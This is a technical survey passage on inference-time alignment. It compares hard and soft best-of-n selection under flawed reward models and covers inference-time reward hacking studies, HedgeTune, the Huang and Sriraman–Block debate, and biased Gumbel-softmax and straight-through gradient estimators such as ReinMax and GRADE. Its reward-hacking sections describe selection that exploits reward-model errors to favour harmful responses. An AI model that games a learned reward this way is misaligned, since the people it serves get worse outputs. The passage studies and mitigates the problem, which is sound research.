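Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5. The second and third scores are accurate, but the first response is harmful and has a true value of −2. The hard maximum selects the harmful response. At λ = 1, the soft version selects the three responses 41%, 34% and 25% of the time, for an average true value of 0.75. The table compares this case with one in which the first response has a true value of 3.0.

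| λ | Average true value, first response worth −2 | Average true value, first response worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard maximum) | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.40 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 2.77 |
| Even choice | 1.10 | 2.77 |

When the scores are accurate, a soft choice at λ = 1 does 0.19 worse than the hard maximum. When the top score is wrong, it does 2.75 better, but ignoring the reward model would do better still. The second response is the best one in that case, and no value of λ makes the method choose it reliably.

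Measured by the learned reward, the soft choice averages 2.81 and the hard choice 3.0, so the relaxation gap is 0.19 whether or not the scores are accurate. Following the discrete rule more closely helps only to the extent that the scores are accurate.

Whether the soft choice is better also depends on how often the error occurs. If the reward model makes this mistake on a share q of prompts and is accurate on the rest, the hard maximum averages 3 − 5q and the soft choice at λ = 1 averages 2.81 − 2.06q. The soft choice beats the hard maximum when q exceeds about 6.6%. Above about 10.3%, an even choice is better than both.

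### The distribution behind the soft choice

As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). This is the optimal policy for RLHF's KL-penalized objective, with λ in place of the penalty coefficient β. Soft best-of-n can therefore approximate the result of reinforcement learning without training a model.

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 1 and n = 16, the bound is 0.017. At λ = 0.1, keeping it below 0.1 takes about 55,000 samples, because a sharply tilted distribution concentrates on responses that the reference model may rarely write.

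The paper also claims that the 1/n rate is the best possible, but its own two-outcome example contradicts this. For two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the divergence is 0.030 at n = 2 and 0.0066 at n = 4. Doubling n cuts the divergence by a factor of more than four, and for large n it falls roughly as 1/n². The upper bound still holds, but it is loose.

A soft choice can also be better when the reward is accurate but the policy should stay close to the reference model. In the paper's example, the reference model writes three responses 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an average reward of 0.42 and a KL divergence of 1.23 from the reference. A tilted distribution with the same average reward has a divergence of only 0.76. Best-of-10 diverges more because it often picks the middle response, which makes that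 response much more likely but adds little reward.

These results concern only the learned reward. Approximating the tilted distribution more closely does not help if the reward model scores responses incorrectly.

### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Suppose the reference model writes a bad response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it above every other response. The error barely affects the reward model's average accuracy, but best-of-n selects that response whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 0.1% of the time at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

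The KL divergence from the reference model is a poor indicator of this. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − 1 + 1/n, which rises only from 3.6 to 5.9 as n goes from 100 to 1,000, while the chance of selecting the bad response rises almost tenfold.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking at this stage as a fall in the average true reward beyond some threshold, while the average learned reward and the KL divergence keep rising. To study when this happens, they convert each learned score to a percentile u among the reference model's responses. Best-of-n then selects percentiles with density n·u^(n−1), so the average selected percentile is n/(n + 1).

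In the toy example, the true reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th.

| n | Average percentile of the selected response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Their condition for this pattern is that the true reward rises with the learned score at the lowest percentiles and falls at the highest. They also state that the average of any bounded true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 30th and 60th percentiles and above the 95th, and 0 elsewhere. The average rises from 0.350 at n = 1 to 0.368 at n = 2, falls to 0.302 at n = 5, then climbs toward 1.

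As n grows, the expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one peak if the true reward has a single peak across the percentiles of the proxy reward. Even then, the peak may come so early that choosing between just two responses lowers the expected true reward.

### Setting the amount of softness

Aminian and colleagues derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best achievable true reward. Softness adds λ · log(1/p) to the bound, where p is the chance that the reference model writes a best response. If p is 1% and λ is 0.1, this adds 0.46. But softness also shrinks the term for reward-model error, which depends on an average in which rare errors count for less, instead of the largest error on any response as with the hard maximum.

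With an accurate reward, the upper bound reflects only the loss from softening the choice, so it is smallest for the hard maximum. With an inaccurate reward, an intermediate λ can give a smaller bound. A smaller upper bound does not prove that a method performs better, but the paper's experiment is consistent with this result. Aminian and colleagues generated responses to prompts from a safety dataset with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and used a language-model judge as the true reward. With the weaker of two reward models, best-of-n deteriorated at large n, and softening the choice reduced the decline.

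#### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing n or λ. It needs a one-time sample of responses with both learned and true scores, where the true scores can come from a judge too expensive to use on every response. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert the learned scores to percentiles.
2. Estimate how the average true reward changes as selection becomes sharper.
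3. Find the setting at which this change is zero.

In soft best-of-n, sharpening the choice raises the expected true reward as long as the true reward and the learned percentile have positive covariance across the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. In the three-response example with the harmful response, the covariance is already negative when all three are equally likely to be chosen, so the best setting ignores the learned reward.

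HedgeTune's search assumes that average true reward has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, and the counterexample above shows that it can also fail for best-of-n. A developer who has true scores should therefore plot the average true reward over the whole range of settings instead of relying on the first zero the search finds.

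#### What the experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They then corrupted the learned scores at the top of the range, so that better summaries there received lower scores. They measured performance as the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. With only the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. Both methods used the same n, so the test does not show that soft best-of-n beats a hard maximum over fewer candidates.

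In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labeled by a larger reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. Hacking was more pronounced when they flipped 25% of the labels, and more apparent with less training data. Where hacking occurred, tuned soft best-of-n matched the peak reward of best-of-n, and its reward then stayed nearly level as n grew.

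In that test, soft selection protected against choosing too large an n but did not raise the peak reward. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reached the same reward with fewer samples. In some runs, the learned reward was so misleading that picking a response at random worked best. In others, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large n, so stopping at the first decline would have been a mistake.

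### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best possible n. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

C/n + ε√n,

where C measures how rarely the reference model writes the responses that the comparison policy favors. The first term falls with n because good responses become easier to find, and the second rises because errors do too. At the best n, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01.

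InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative from Huang and colleagues, also makes a soft choice, but its weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of λ = 0.1, exponential weights favor a response with reward 1 over one with reward 0 by a factor of about 22,000. Linear weights at a comparable setting can make a response at most about ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. Huang and colleagues note that exponential tilting can miss the best guarantee at every temperature, so the shape of the relaxation matters as well as λ. On grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method kept its gains.

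In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n, judging methods by win rate against the reference model instead of average true reward. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They measure reward-model error by how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two responses is better. By these measures, best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also report that in the earlier paper's experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed.

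In the three-response example, whether the soft choice beats the hard maximum depends on whether we measure win rate or average value. Suppose the selected response competes against one drawn uniformly at random from the same three, with ties counting as half a win. The hard maximum wins 83% of the time when the scores are accurate and 17% when the top-ranked response is harmful. The soft choice at λ = 1 wins 55% and 48% in the same two cases. By win rate, the soft choice is better only if the harmful response tops the ranking on more than about 48% of prompts, compared with 6.6% by average value. The win-rate threshold is higher because a harmful answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one.

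Win rate is a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, where people's comparisons are often the only evidence of quality, but a poor one when a few responses could do serious harm. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error, as they define it, does not guarantee a small loss of true reward.

Tuned best-of-n still fails, as measured by win rate, if n becomes too large. Sriraman and Block propose sorting the n responses by score and choosing at random, with equal probability, among the top n/M. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the choice is among the best 100. However large n becomes, no response is more than about M times as likely as under the reference model, so the overrated response that appears once in 10,000 tries would be selected at most about 0.1% of the time. This method is also a soft maximum, but it uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward does not affect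 it, unlike soft best-of-n. A developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where n can be limited.

### Correcting the score before choosing

Softening the choice discounts good and bad scores alike. A more direct remedy is to improve the score with other information, such as how likely the reference model considers each response. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose responses with probability proportional to

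π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(w · r(x, y)).

Raising α gives more weight to responses that are likely under the reference model, and w controls how much the learned reward counts. Setting α = 1 and w ≥ 0 essentially gives HedgeTune's version of soft selection. Wang and colleagues instead fit both weights on a small set of prompts with known answers.

The experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a vision-language model and an artificial reward that favored wrong answers at a chosen rate. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when choosing its most likely answer. Following the reward alone matched the reward's accuracy, so a reward that was right half the time gave worse answers than the model alone. The fitted combination generally did better than the model or the reward alone. When the reward was less accurate than guessing (about 40%), the fitted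 w became negative, so the combination treated a high reward as evidence against an answer.

A second experiment separates the effect of the score's quality from the effect of choosing softly. Wang and colleagues scored each candidate solution to a math problem by combining the likelihoods that four language models gave it, with weights fitted on 200 problems. They compared a soft choice with a hard maximum over the same combined score. The table gives average accuracy for 20 to 200 candidates on the other 1,119 problems.

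| Model writing the candidates | One response | Soft choice | Hard maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The hard maximum had the higher average for all four models, though the reported error ranges overlap for every model except Qwen3-0.6B. Fitting the score used the soft choice because its expected accuracy changes smoothly with the weights and so provides a gradient.

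The earlier finding that sharper versions of NDCG lowered win rates is harder to interpret, because changing the temperature also changed how far training moved the policy. With a fixed set of candidates, a developer can test the selection rule alone by having a trusted judge score both the hard and soft picks. If the judge scores the soft picks higher, the reward model is probably overrating some of its top-scoring responses, and those are the ones to inspect and relabel. This check is also worth doing before training on the selected responses.

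## Sampling tokens: how Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients go wrong

Unlike best-of-n selection, some training methods backpropagate the gradient of a reward through the tokens sampled from the policy, as GRADE and several speech systems in the next section do. To pass the gradient through the sampling step, they use either Gumbel-softmax or a straight-through estimator. Both can steadily push a policy toward the worse of two tokens. Lowering the temperature τ can correct this but makes the gradients noisier, and with straight-through methods some bias can remain at any temperature.

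### From a random draw to a mixture

The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness of a draw from the probabilities. For each token i with probability π_i, draw a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_i = −log(−log u_i). Then pick the token with the largest value of

log π_i + g_i.

Choosing the token with the largest log π_i + g_i selects token i with probability exactly π_i. The quantity −log u_i behaves like an exponential waiting time with mean 1, so dividing it by π_i gives a waiting time with mean 1/π_i, or rate π_i. Since log π_i + g_i is minus the logarithm of this second waiting time, the token with the largest sum has the shortest wait. The probability that a token has the shortest wait is proportional to its rate, π_i.

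The only remaining jump is the choice of the largest value. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax, so that token i receives the weight

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.49, −0.10 and −1.91, so the hard draw is B, which has the largest sum. The same noise gives the following mixtures.

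| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard draw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

A language model represents each token as a vector (its embedding), so its input can also be a mixture of tokens, represented by the weighted average of their vectors. At τ = 10, this average is close to an even blend of all three tokens regardless of the noise. Jang and colleagues point out that the average over many draws also moves toward equal weights as τ rises, so a high temperature distorts the policy's probabilities as well as blurring each sample.

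### A correct gradient for a different objective

The Gumbel-softmax gradient is correct only for the relaxed objective, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes. An example with two outcomes shows how much the relaxed and discrete objectives can differ.

Let b be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 when b is 0 and 0.3025 when b is 1, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p. Its gradient with respect to p is 0.1 everywhere, so training should lower p to 0.

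Gumbel-softmax replaces b with a mixture y between 0 and 1. A mixture near 0.45 has almost no loss, although no real draw can produce it. At τ = 1, the expected loss of the mixture is 0.2025 when p is 0 but only about 0.082 when p is 0.38. Training settles at p = 0.38, so the policy draws the worse outcome 38% of the time.

In this example, training goes to p = 0 only if τ is at most 0.1. More generally, if the loss is (b − c)² with c between 0 and 0.5, τ must be at most 1 − 2c, the difference in loss between the two outcomes. As c approaches 0.5, this limit approaches zero. This explains why Gumbel estimators break down on this loss when c is very close to 0.5, a finding that *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) credits to Tucker and colleagues (2017).

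Such a low temperature makes individual gradients very noisy. At p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the gradient with respect to p averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Averaging about 280 draws brings the standard error down to the size of the mean gradient. At τ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.28.

Gradually lowering the temperature τ does not always avoid the problem. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that gradients diverged in its image-modeling experiments when τ fell too low. The researchers had to set a lower limit on τ, and even then had to clip occasional extreme gradients that would have ruined the run.

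### Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator avoids mixtures in the forward pass, the computation that produces the output. Let D be the sampled token, written as a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for the others, and let π be the list of probabilities. The estimator passes on

D + π − sg(π),

where sg is the stop-gradient operation (called "detach" in some software). It leaves a value unchanged but tells the software to treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The two π terms cancel in the forward pass, so the output is exactly D. In the backward pass, D and sg(π) contribute nothing, and the gradient flows through π as if the model had output its probabilities.

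In the two-outcome example, the gradient with respect to p is 2(b − 0.45), or 1.1 when b is 1 and −0.9 when b is 0. Its average is

1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45).

At p = 0.3, the average straight-through gradient is −0.30, while the true gradient is +0.10, so gradient descent raises p when it should lower it. Above p = 0.45 the sign is right, and training lowers p until it reaches 0.45, where the average straight-through gradient is zero. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 at p = 0 and 0.2525 at p = 0.5.

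The average gradient equals the gradient of (p − 0.45)², the loss the model would have if it output p. Training has driven that loss to zero, but the model never outputs 0.45. Every forward pass used an actual discrete outcome, so there was no relaxation gap that could have revealed the problem.

The Gumbel version passes D + y − sg(y) forward, where y is the Gumbel-softmax mixture and D is the hard draw from the same noise. Jang and colleagues proposed it for cases where the rest of the system accepts only discrete values. In this example, it does little better than the plain version at τ = 1.

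| Method | Value of p where training settles at τ = 1 | Expected loss of real draws | Temperatures at which p goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0 | 0.2025 | not applicable |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.38 | 0.240 | up to 0.1 |
| Plain straight-through | 0.45 | 0.2475 | none |
| Straight-through Gumbel | 0.43 | 0.246 | up to about 0.07 |

Some versions of plain straight-through also apply a temperature to the probabilities in the backward pass. This changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so p still settles at 0.45. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports results that match this distinction, from a comparison of temperatures from 0.1 to 5 on an image-modeling task. Straight-through Gumbel worked best at τ of 1 or less, where a lower temperature reduces bias, while plain straight-through worked best at 1 or more, where a higher temperature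 can only make the gradient steadier.

### Why straight-through is a first-order approximation

Liu and colleagues explain the bias by writing the true gradient as a comparison between every pair of tokens:

Σ_i Σ_j π_j · [f(i) − f(j)] · ∂π_i/∂θ.

Here f(i) is the loss if the model draws token i, and θ stands for the logits. Computing this exactly requires evaluating the loss separately for every token. They prove that plain straight-through, on average, replaces the difference f(i) − f(j) with a straight-line prediction that extends the slope of the loss at the drawn token j to token i. This first-order approximation, known in numerical analysis as Euler's method, is exact when the loss is linear between tokens.

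The loss in the example curves too much for such a prediction to be accurate. At b = 0 the slope is −0.9, which predicts that switching to 1 would reduce the loss by 0.9, but it would actually increase the loss by 0.1. At b = 1 the slope is 1.1, which predicts the right direction but 11 times the actual change. When p is low, most draws are 0, so the prediction in the wrong direction dominates.

#### ReinMax

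ReinMax, Liu and colleagues' correction, replaces the single slope with the average of the slopes at the two tokens. This is Heun's method, which is second-order and therefore exact for any quadratic loss. In the example, the average is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.10, which equals the true gradient.

A single draw reveals only one of the two slopes, so ReinMax reweights the slope it has. With J(q) standing for the derivative of the softmax at probabilities q, the estimator is

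f′(D) · [2J((π + D)/2) − ½J(π)].

With two outcomes and a gradient taken with respect to p, ReinMax divides the observed slope by twice the probability of the outcome drawn. At p = 0.3, the estimate is 1.1/0.6 = 1.83 in 30% of draws and −0.9/1.4 = −0.64 in the other 70%, for an average of 0.10. The standard deviation is 1.13, compared with 0.92 for plain straight-through. ReinMax needs no extra evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

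Liu and colleagues tested this problem with 128 independent binary variables, using the distance from 0.45 raised to the power 1.5, 2 or 3. For all three powers, ReinMax converged fastest and came close to the optimum, while plain straight-through did poorly. Straight-through Gumbel ended close to ReinMax after a search over settings. ReinMax's average gradient is exact only for the power of 2. It is about half the true value for 1.5 and about twice the true value for 3, but its sign is always correct, which is enough to reach p = 0 in this problem.

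The estimated gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose we add b(1 − b)(b − 0.5) to the original loss. This term is zero at both 0 and 1, so the true gradient is still 0.10. But it lowers the slope at each end by 0.5, so the average slope becomes −0.40, and ReinMax drives p to 1, the worse outcome. A reward model could have slopes like these, since training it on real tokens directly constrains only its scores at those tokens, not its slopes.

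Ordinary Gumbel-softmax gets this case right if τ is low enough. Its mixtures take values throughout the range from 0 to 1, so as τ falls, its average gradient adds up the slopes along the whole path and recovers the true difference in loss. However, its gradients have the high variance already described, and the loss function must give sensible slopes for mixtures it may never have been trained on.

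### What Rao-Blackwellization fixes

Many different noise values lead to the same drawn token. In straight-through Gumbel, the loss and its slope depend only on that token, but the backward pass also depends on the exact noise, which adds unnecessary variation to the gradient. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) reduces this variation with a method called Gumbel-Rao, which keeps the drawn token, generates many noise values that would have produced it, and averages the softmax derivative over them. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, this averaging leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cannot increase its variance.

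In the example, at p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the straight-through Gumbel gradient has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. With unlimited averaging, the estimate is either 1.1 or −0.9, depending only on the draw, so the standard deviation falls to 1.0 while the mean stays at 0.10. At τ = 1, training still settles at p = 0.43, because averaging does not change where the expected gradient is zero.

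Removing the excess noise makes very low temperatures usable. *Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023) shows that Gumbel-Rao has a simple limit as τ approaches zero, called ZGR, which needs no noise averaging. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) then proved that ZGR is the same estimator as ReinMax, which was reached by improving the prediction between tokens rather than by lowering the temperature.

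As the temperature τ approaches zero, the average gradient of straight-through Gumbel approaches that of ReinMax. The bias then vanishes for linear and quadratic losses, but it can persist for others, such as the loss with the added cubic term.

### The Soft-Di[M]O lemma

A 2025 result appears to contradict this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, study image generators that produce all their discrete image tokens in one step. They include a lemma about straight-through Gumbel that assumes the loss is smooth, with a bounded second derivative and a gradient that does not change too quickly between the token embeddings. The bias is then at most

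C · E‖e_hard − e_soft‖ + O(τ) + O(‖Σ‖),

where e_hard is the embedding of the drawn token, e_soft is the embedding of the mixture from the same noise, and Σ measures how widely the embeddings vary under the model's probabilities. C is a constant, and the O terms are at most proportional to τ and to the size of Σ. The lemma adds that if the most likely token has a probability below 1 and the loss has a nonzero slope there, the bias does not vanish as τ approaches zero.

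The bound is useful at a fixed τ, where the hard and soft embeddings differ. But the added claim does not follow from it, because an upper bound on the bias does not prove that there is any bias. The bound's first term also shrinks to zero as τ falls, because for any given noise the mixture approaches the drawn token (exact ties have probability zero). The two-outcome example meets all the lemma's conditions, with a second derivative of 2 everywhere and a slope of −0.9 at b = 0, yet its bias disappears as τ approaches zero. The conclusion holds for some losses because they curve in more complicated ways than a quadratic.

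Zhu and colleagues use the lemma to argue for soft embeddings, which give the loss function the average embedding under the model's probabilities, without random noise. They show that when the model is confident, the loss at this average is close to the expected loss over sampled tokens. This limits the relaxation gap, but the lemma concerns the gradient bias of straight-through Gumbel, so the two results do not show which method has the better gradient.

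In the two-outcome example, soft embeddings replace b with p, so the loss is (p − 0.45)² and training again settles at p = 0.45. At p = 0.01 the relaxation gap is only 0.0099, but the gradient is −0.88 instead of +0.10. Training therefore pushes a confident, almost correct model toward the worse answer.

Soft embeddings still worked well in the image generators, reaching an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels when combined with adversarial training. FID measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. Images may tolerate token changes unusually well. Zhu and colleagues note that a decoded image often looks much the same after some of its tokens change, whereas a small change in wording can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless.

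### Comparisons on image models

Most direct comparisons of these estimators use variational autoencoders (VAEs) that compress an image into a few discrete codes and then reconstruct it. The score is the negative evidence lower bound, an upper bound on how badly the model predicts the images, so lower is better.

Jang and colleagues trained with mixtures but evaluated with discrete samples, so their scores include any harm from the relaxation gap. Ordinary Gumbel-softmax beat its straight-through version in all four of their tests. On a VAE with categorical codes, it scored 101.5 (lower is better), compared with 107.8 for straight-through Gumbel and 110.9 for plain straight-through. Training on mixtures therefore did less harm in these tests than combining a hard forward pass with a soft gradient. They never lowered τ below 0.5 in the VAE runs. That temperature would fail in the two-outcome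 example, so the VAE task evidently did not depend on telling apart outcomes with nearly equal losses.

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, compared straight-through estimators and tried to reduce ReinMax's variance. After 50 epochs of training on a small VAE, ReinMax's gradient had a standard deviation of 7.40, compared with 2.73 for plain straight-through. They traced the difference to the term that averages the probabilities with the drawn token. Replacing the random token in that term with the most likely one reduced the standard deviation to 2.87, but made the bias too large for the method to work.

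They propose two less drastic changes. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV uses a control variate, which subtracts a quantity that fluctuates with the noisy term and adds back an estimate of that quantity's average. The table gives their training scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for four of the six VAE sizes they tested. Each heading gives the number of categories per code, then the number of codes. GST-1.0 is a 2022 variant of straight-through Gumbel.

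| Estimator | 8 × 4 | 4 × 24 | 64 × 8 | 10 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | 136.40 | 112.21 | 113.97 | 136.73 |
| Straight-through Gumbel | 127.59 | 101.49 | 103.87 | 99.80 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 125.65 | 100.14 | 112.48 | 102.28 |
| GST-1.0 | 128.31 | 101.64 | 102.41 | 98.66 |
| ReinMax | 125.08 | 99.88 | 101.09 | 98.50 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.31 | 100.41 | 100.24 | 98.61 |
| ReinMax-CV | 124.94 | 100.19 | 100.66 | 98.07 |

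Switching from plain straight-through to ReinMax improved the score by more than 11 points at every size. (The 136.73 at 10 × 30 may be an anomaly, since Liu and colleagues report 112.63 for the same method and size.) The newer methods changed it by less than 1 point. ReinMax-CV beat ReinMax at four of the six sizes on training data and at five on test data. On training data, ReinMax-Rao beat ReinMax at only the two sizes with the most categories per code, 16 and 64. Both new methods average over extra noise samples, and Wang and Bui say this makes such estimators about three times slower. The paper does not show that the new methods are better for the same computing time.

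The Gumbel-Rao results are harder to explain. At 64 × 8, Gumbel-Rao scored almost 9 points worse than straight-through Gumbel, although at the same temperature it should have the same bias and no more variance. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap at that size. The two methods may have used different temperatures, or the extra noise in straight-through Gumbel may have helped training escape poor solutions. Running both at several fixed temperatures would help separate these explanations.

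Wang and Bui also measured bias by comparing each estimator's average gradient with the exact one, which can be computed for the 8 × 4 model because it has only 4,096 possible codes. ReinMax had the least bias, followed by ReinMax-CV and ReinMax-Rao, and their variances ran in the opposite order. In theory, the control variate in ReinMax-CV should add no bias. Wang and Bui attribute the bias of ReinMax-CV to Gumbel-Rao code that ignores part of a derivative, but that seems doubtful, because the code computes the softmax derivative that Rao-Blackwellization is supposed to average. The bias more likely arises because ReinMax-CV evaluates its correction at shifted logits, using noise that selected the token under the original logits. At the shifted logits, that noise no longer follows the distribution required for the correction.

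Finally, they tried weighting the two slopes unequally, but equal weights worked best. They explain this by treating the change in loss between two tokens as the area under a curve of slopes. Plain straight-through approximates the area with a rectangle, while ReinMax uses a trapezoid, the natural choice when only the two end slopes are known. A closer approximation would need either the slope at a mixture halfway between the tokens or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

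Hooper and Shekhovtsov approach the trade-off more systematically by considering all estimators that are linear in the loss and unbiased for linear losses, then solving for the one with the least variance. One version is also unbiased for quadratic losses, while another allows some quadratic bias to reduce variance. They report that these estimators match or beat existing ones across their synthetic problems and VAEs.

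Sampling from a language model is a much larger problem than any of these tests. The VAEs choose among at most 64 categories, while a language model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more. A language model also draws tokens in sequence, so each draw changes the probabilities of later ones.

A developer can check for this kind of bias at a single position in a text by substituting each of the few most likely tokens, generating the rest of the response several times for each, and comparing the average rewards. If the estimator's average gradient favors a token with a lower average reward, it is pushing the policy the wrong way at that position. Policy gradients, covered later, avoid this bias by using the reward of the sampled tokens without differentiating it.

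## Sending reward gradients through generated text and speech

Some training methods differentiate a reward model and pass the gradient back through the generated tokens to the policy. In the main experiment on text, this approach produced higher rewards than policy gradients, but the outputs were evaluated only with the reward model used in training. In speech, it made pronunciation more accurate and raised listeners' ratings of emotion, but also introduced mouth clicks and other artifacts. The evidence suggests the reward model was the main cause of those artifacts, although gradient bias may also have contributed.

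### From the reward model back to the policy

At each position, the policy's logits are converted into a list of token weights. Gumbel-softmax spreads the weight across tokens, while a straight-through estimator puts it all on one. Multiplying the list by the policy's embedding table gives the policy's next input vector, and multiplying it by the reward model's embedding table gives the reward model's input vector at that position. The reward model scores the complete response, and backpropagation carries the score's gradient through the input vectors, token weights and logits to the policy's parameters.

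The policy and the reward model need the same vocabulary, because each entry in the list must refer to the same token in both embedding tables. The reward must also be differentiable, which excludes human ratings and software tests unless a learned model stands in for them.

A token affects the reward directly, because the reward model reads it, and indirectly, by changing the tokens that follow. Policy-gradient methods never differentiate through a sampled token. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that this leaves out little when the policy is nearly certain of each token. Their bound on the missing part is proportional to √(H/log V), where H is the policy's entropy at that position and V is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, the square root is 0.10 for an entropy of 0.1 and 0.44 for an entropy of 2. Differentiating through tokens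 can therefore add most where the policy is uncertain, but the token mixtures used to do this are also least like real tokens there.

In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) define two distances that usually grow with this uncertainty. The vocabulary error is the distance from a mixture to the nearest real token embedding. A large vocabulary error makes a relaxation gap likely, because the reward model was trained only on real tokens. The approximation error is the distance between the sampled token and the mixture, and it can make straight-through gradients inaccurate.

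Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, feeds the reward model a blend of the sampled token and the mixture, with more weight on the sampled token when entropy is high. They argue that this improves on the straight-through gradient at every entropy level because it always shrinks the approximation error. But a smaller approximation error need not mean less gradient bias. In the previous section's two-outcome example, the average input is p for any blend. The slope of a squared loss is linear in the input, so the average gradient is still 2(p − 0.45) and training still settles at p = 0.45. The blend reduces only the variance. It may help more with reward models whose slope is not linear in the input. They report better results than with straight-through guidance on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel.

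### GRADE on film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied the whole pipeline to Qwen3-4B, training a small set of added weights. The model had to continue a film review from its first one or two sentences, writing up to 64 tokens of positive text. The reward model was a sentiment classifier built on the same Qwen3-4B, with a small output layer trained on 5,000 reviews, and its accuracy was above 90%. Training lasted 250 steps of 16 prompts each. Nel compared mixtures and straight-through Gumbel with two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO.

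| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Spread of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax mixtures | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | not reported |

#### Two scores for the mixture variant

The mixture variant's reward stayed near 0.35 throughout training, but its test reward was 0.590. The training reward was almost certainly lower because it was computed on token mixtures. Nel defines the training reward on soft token sequences and lists as a limitation that the models train on soft tokens but are tested with hard sampling, although the paper never states how the plotted curve was scored. If it was scored on mixtures, the relaxation gap was about 0.24, and the reward model gave the mixtures lower scores than the sampled text.

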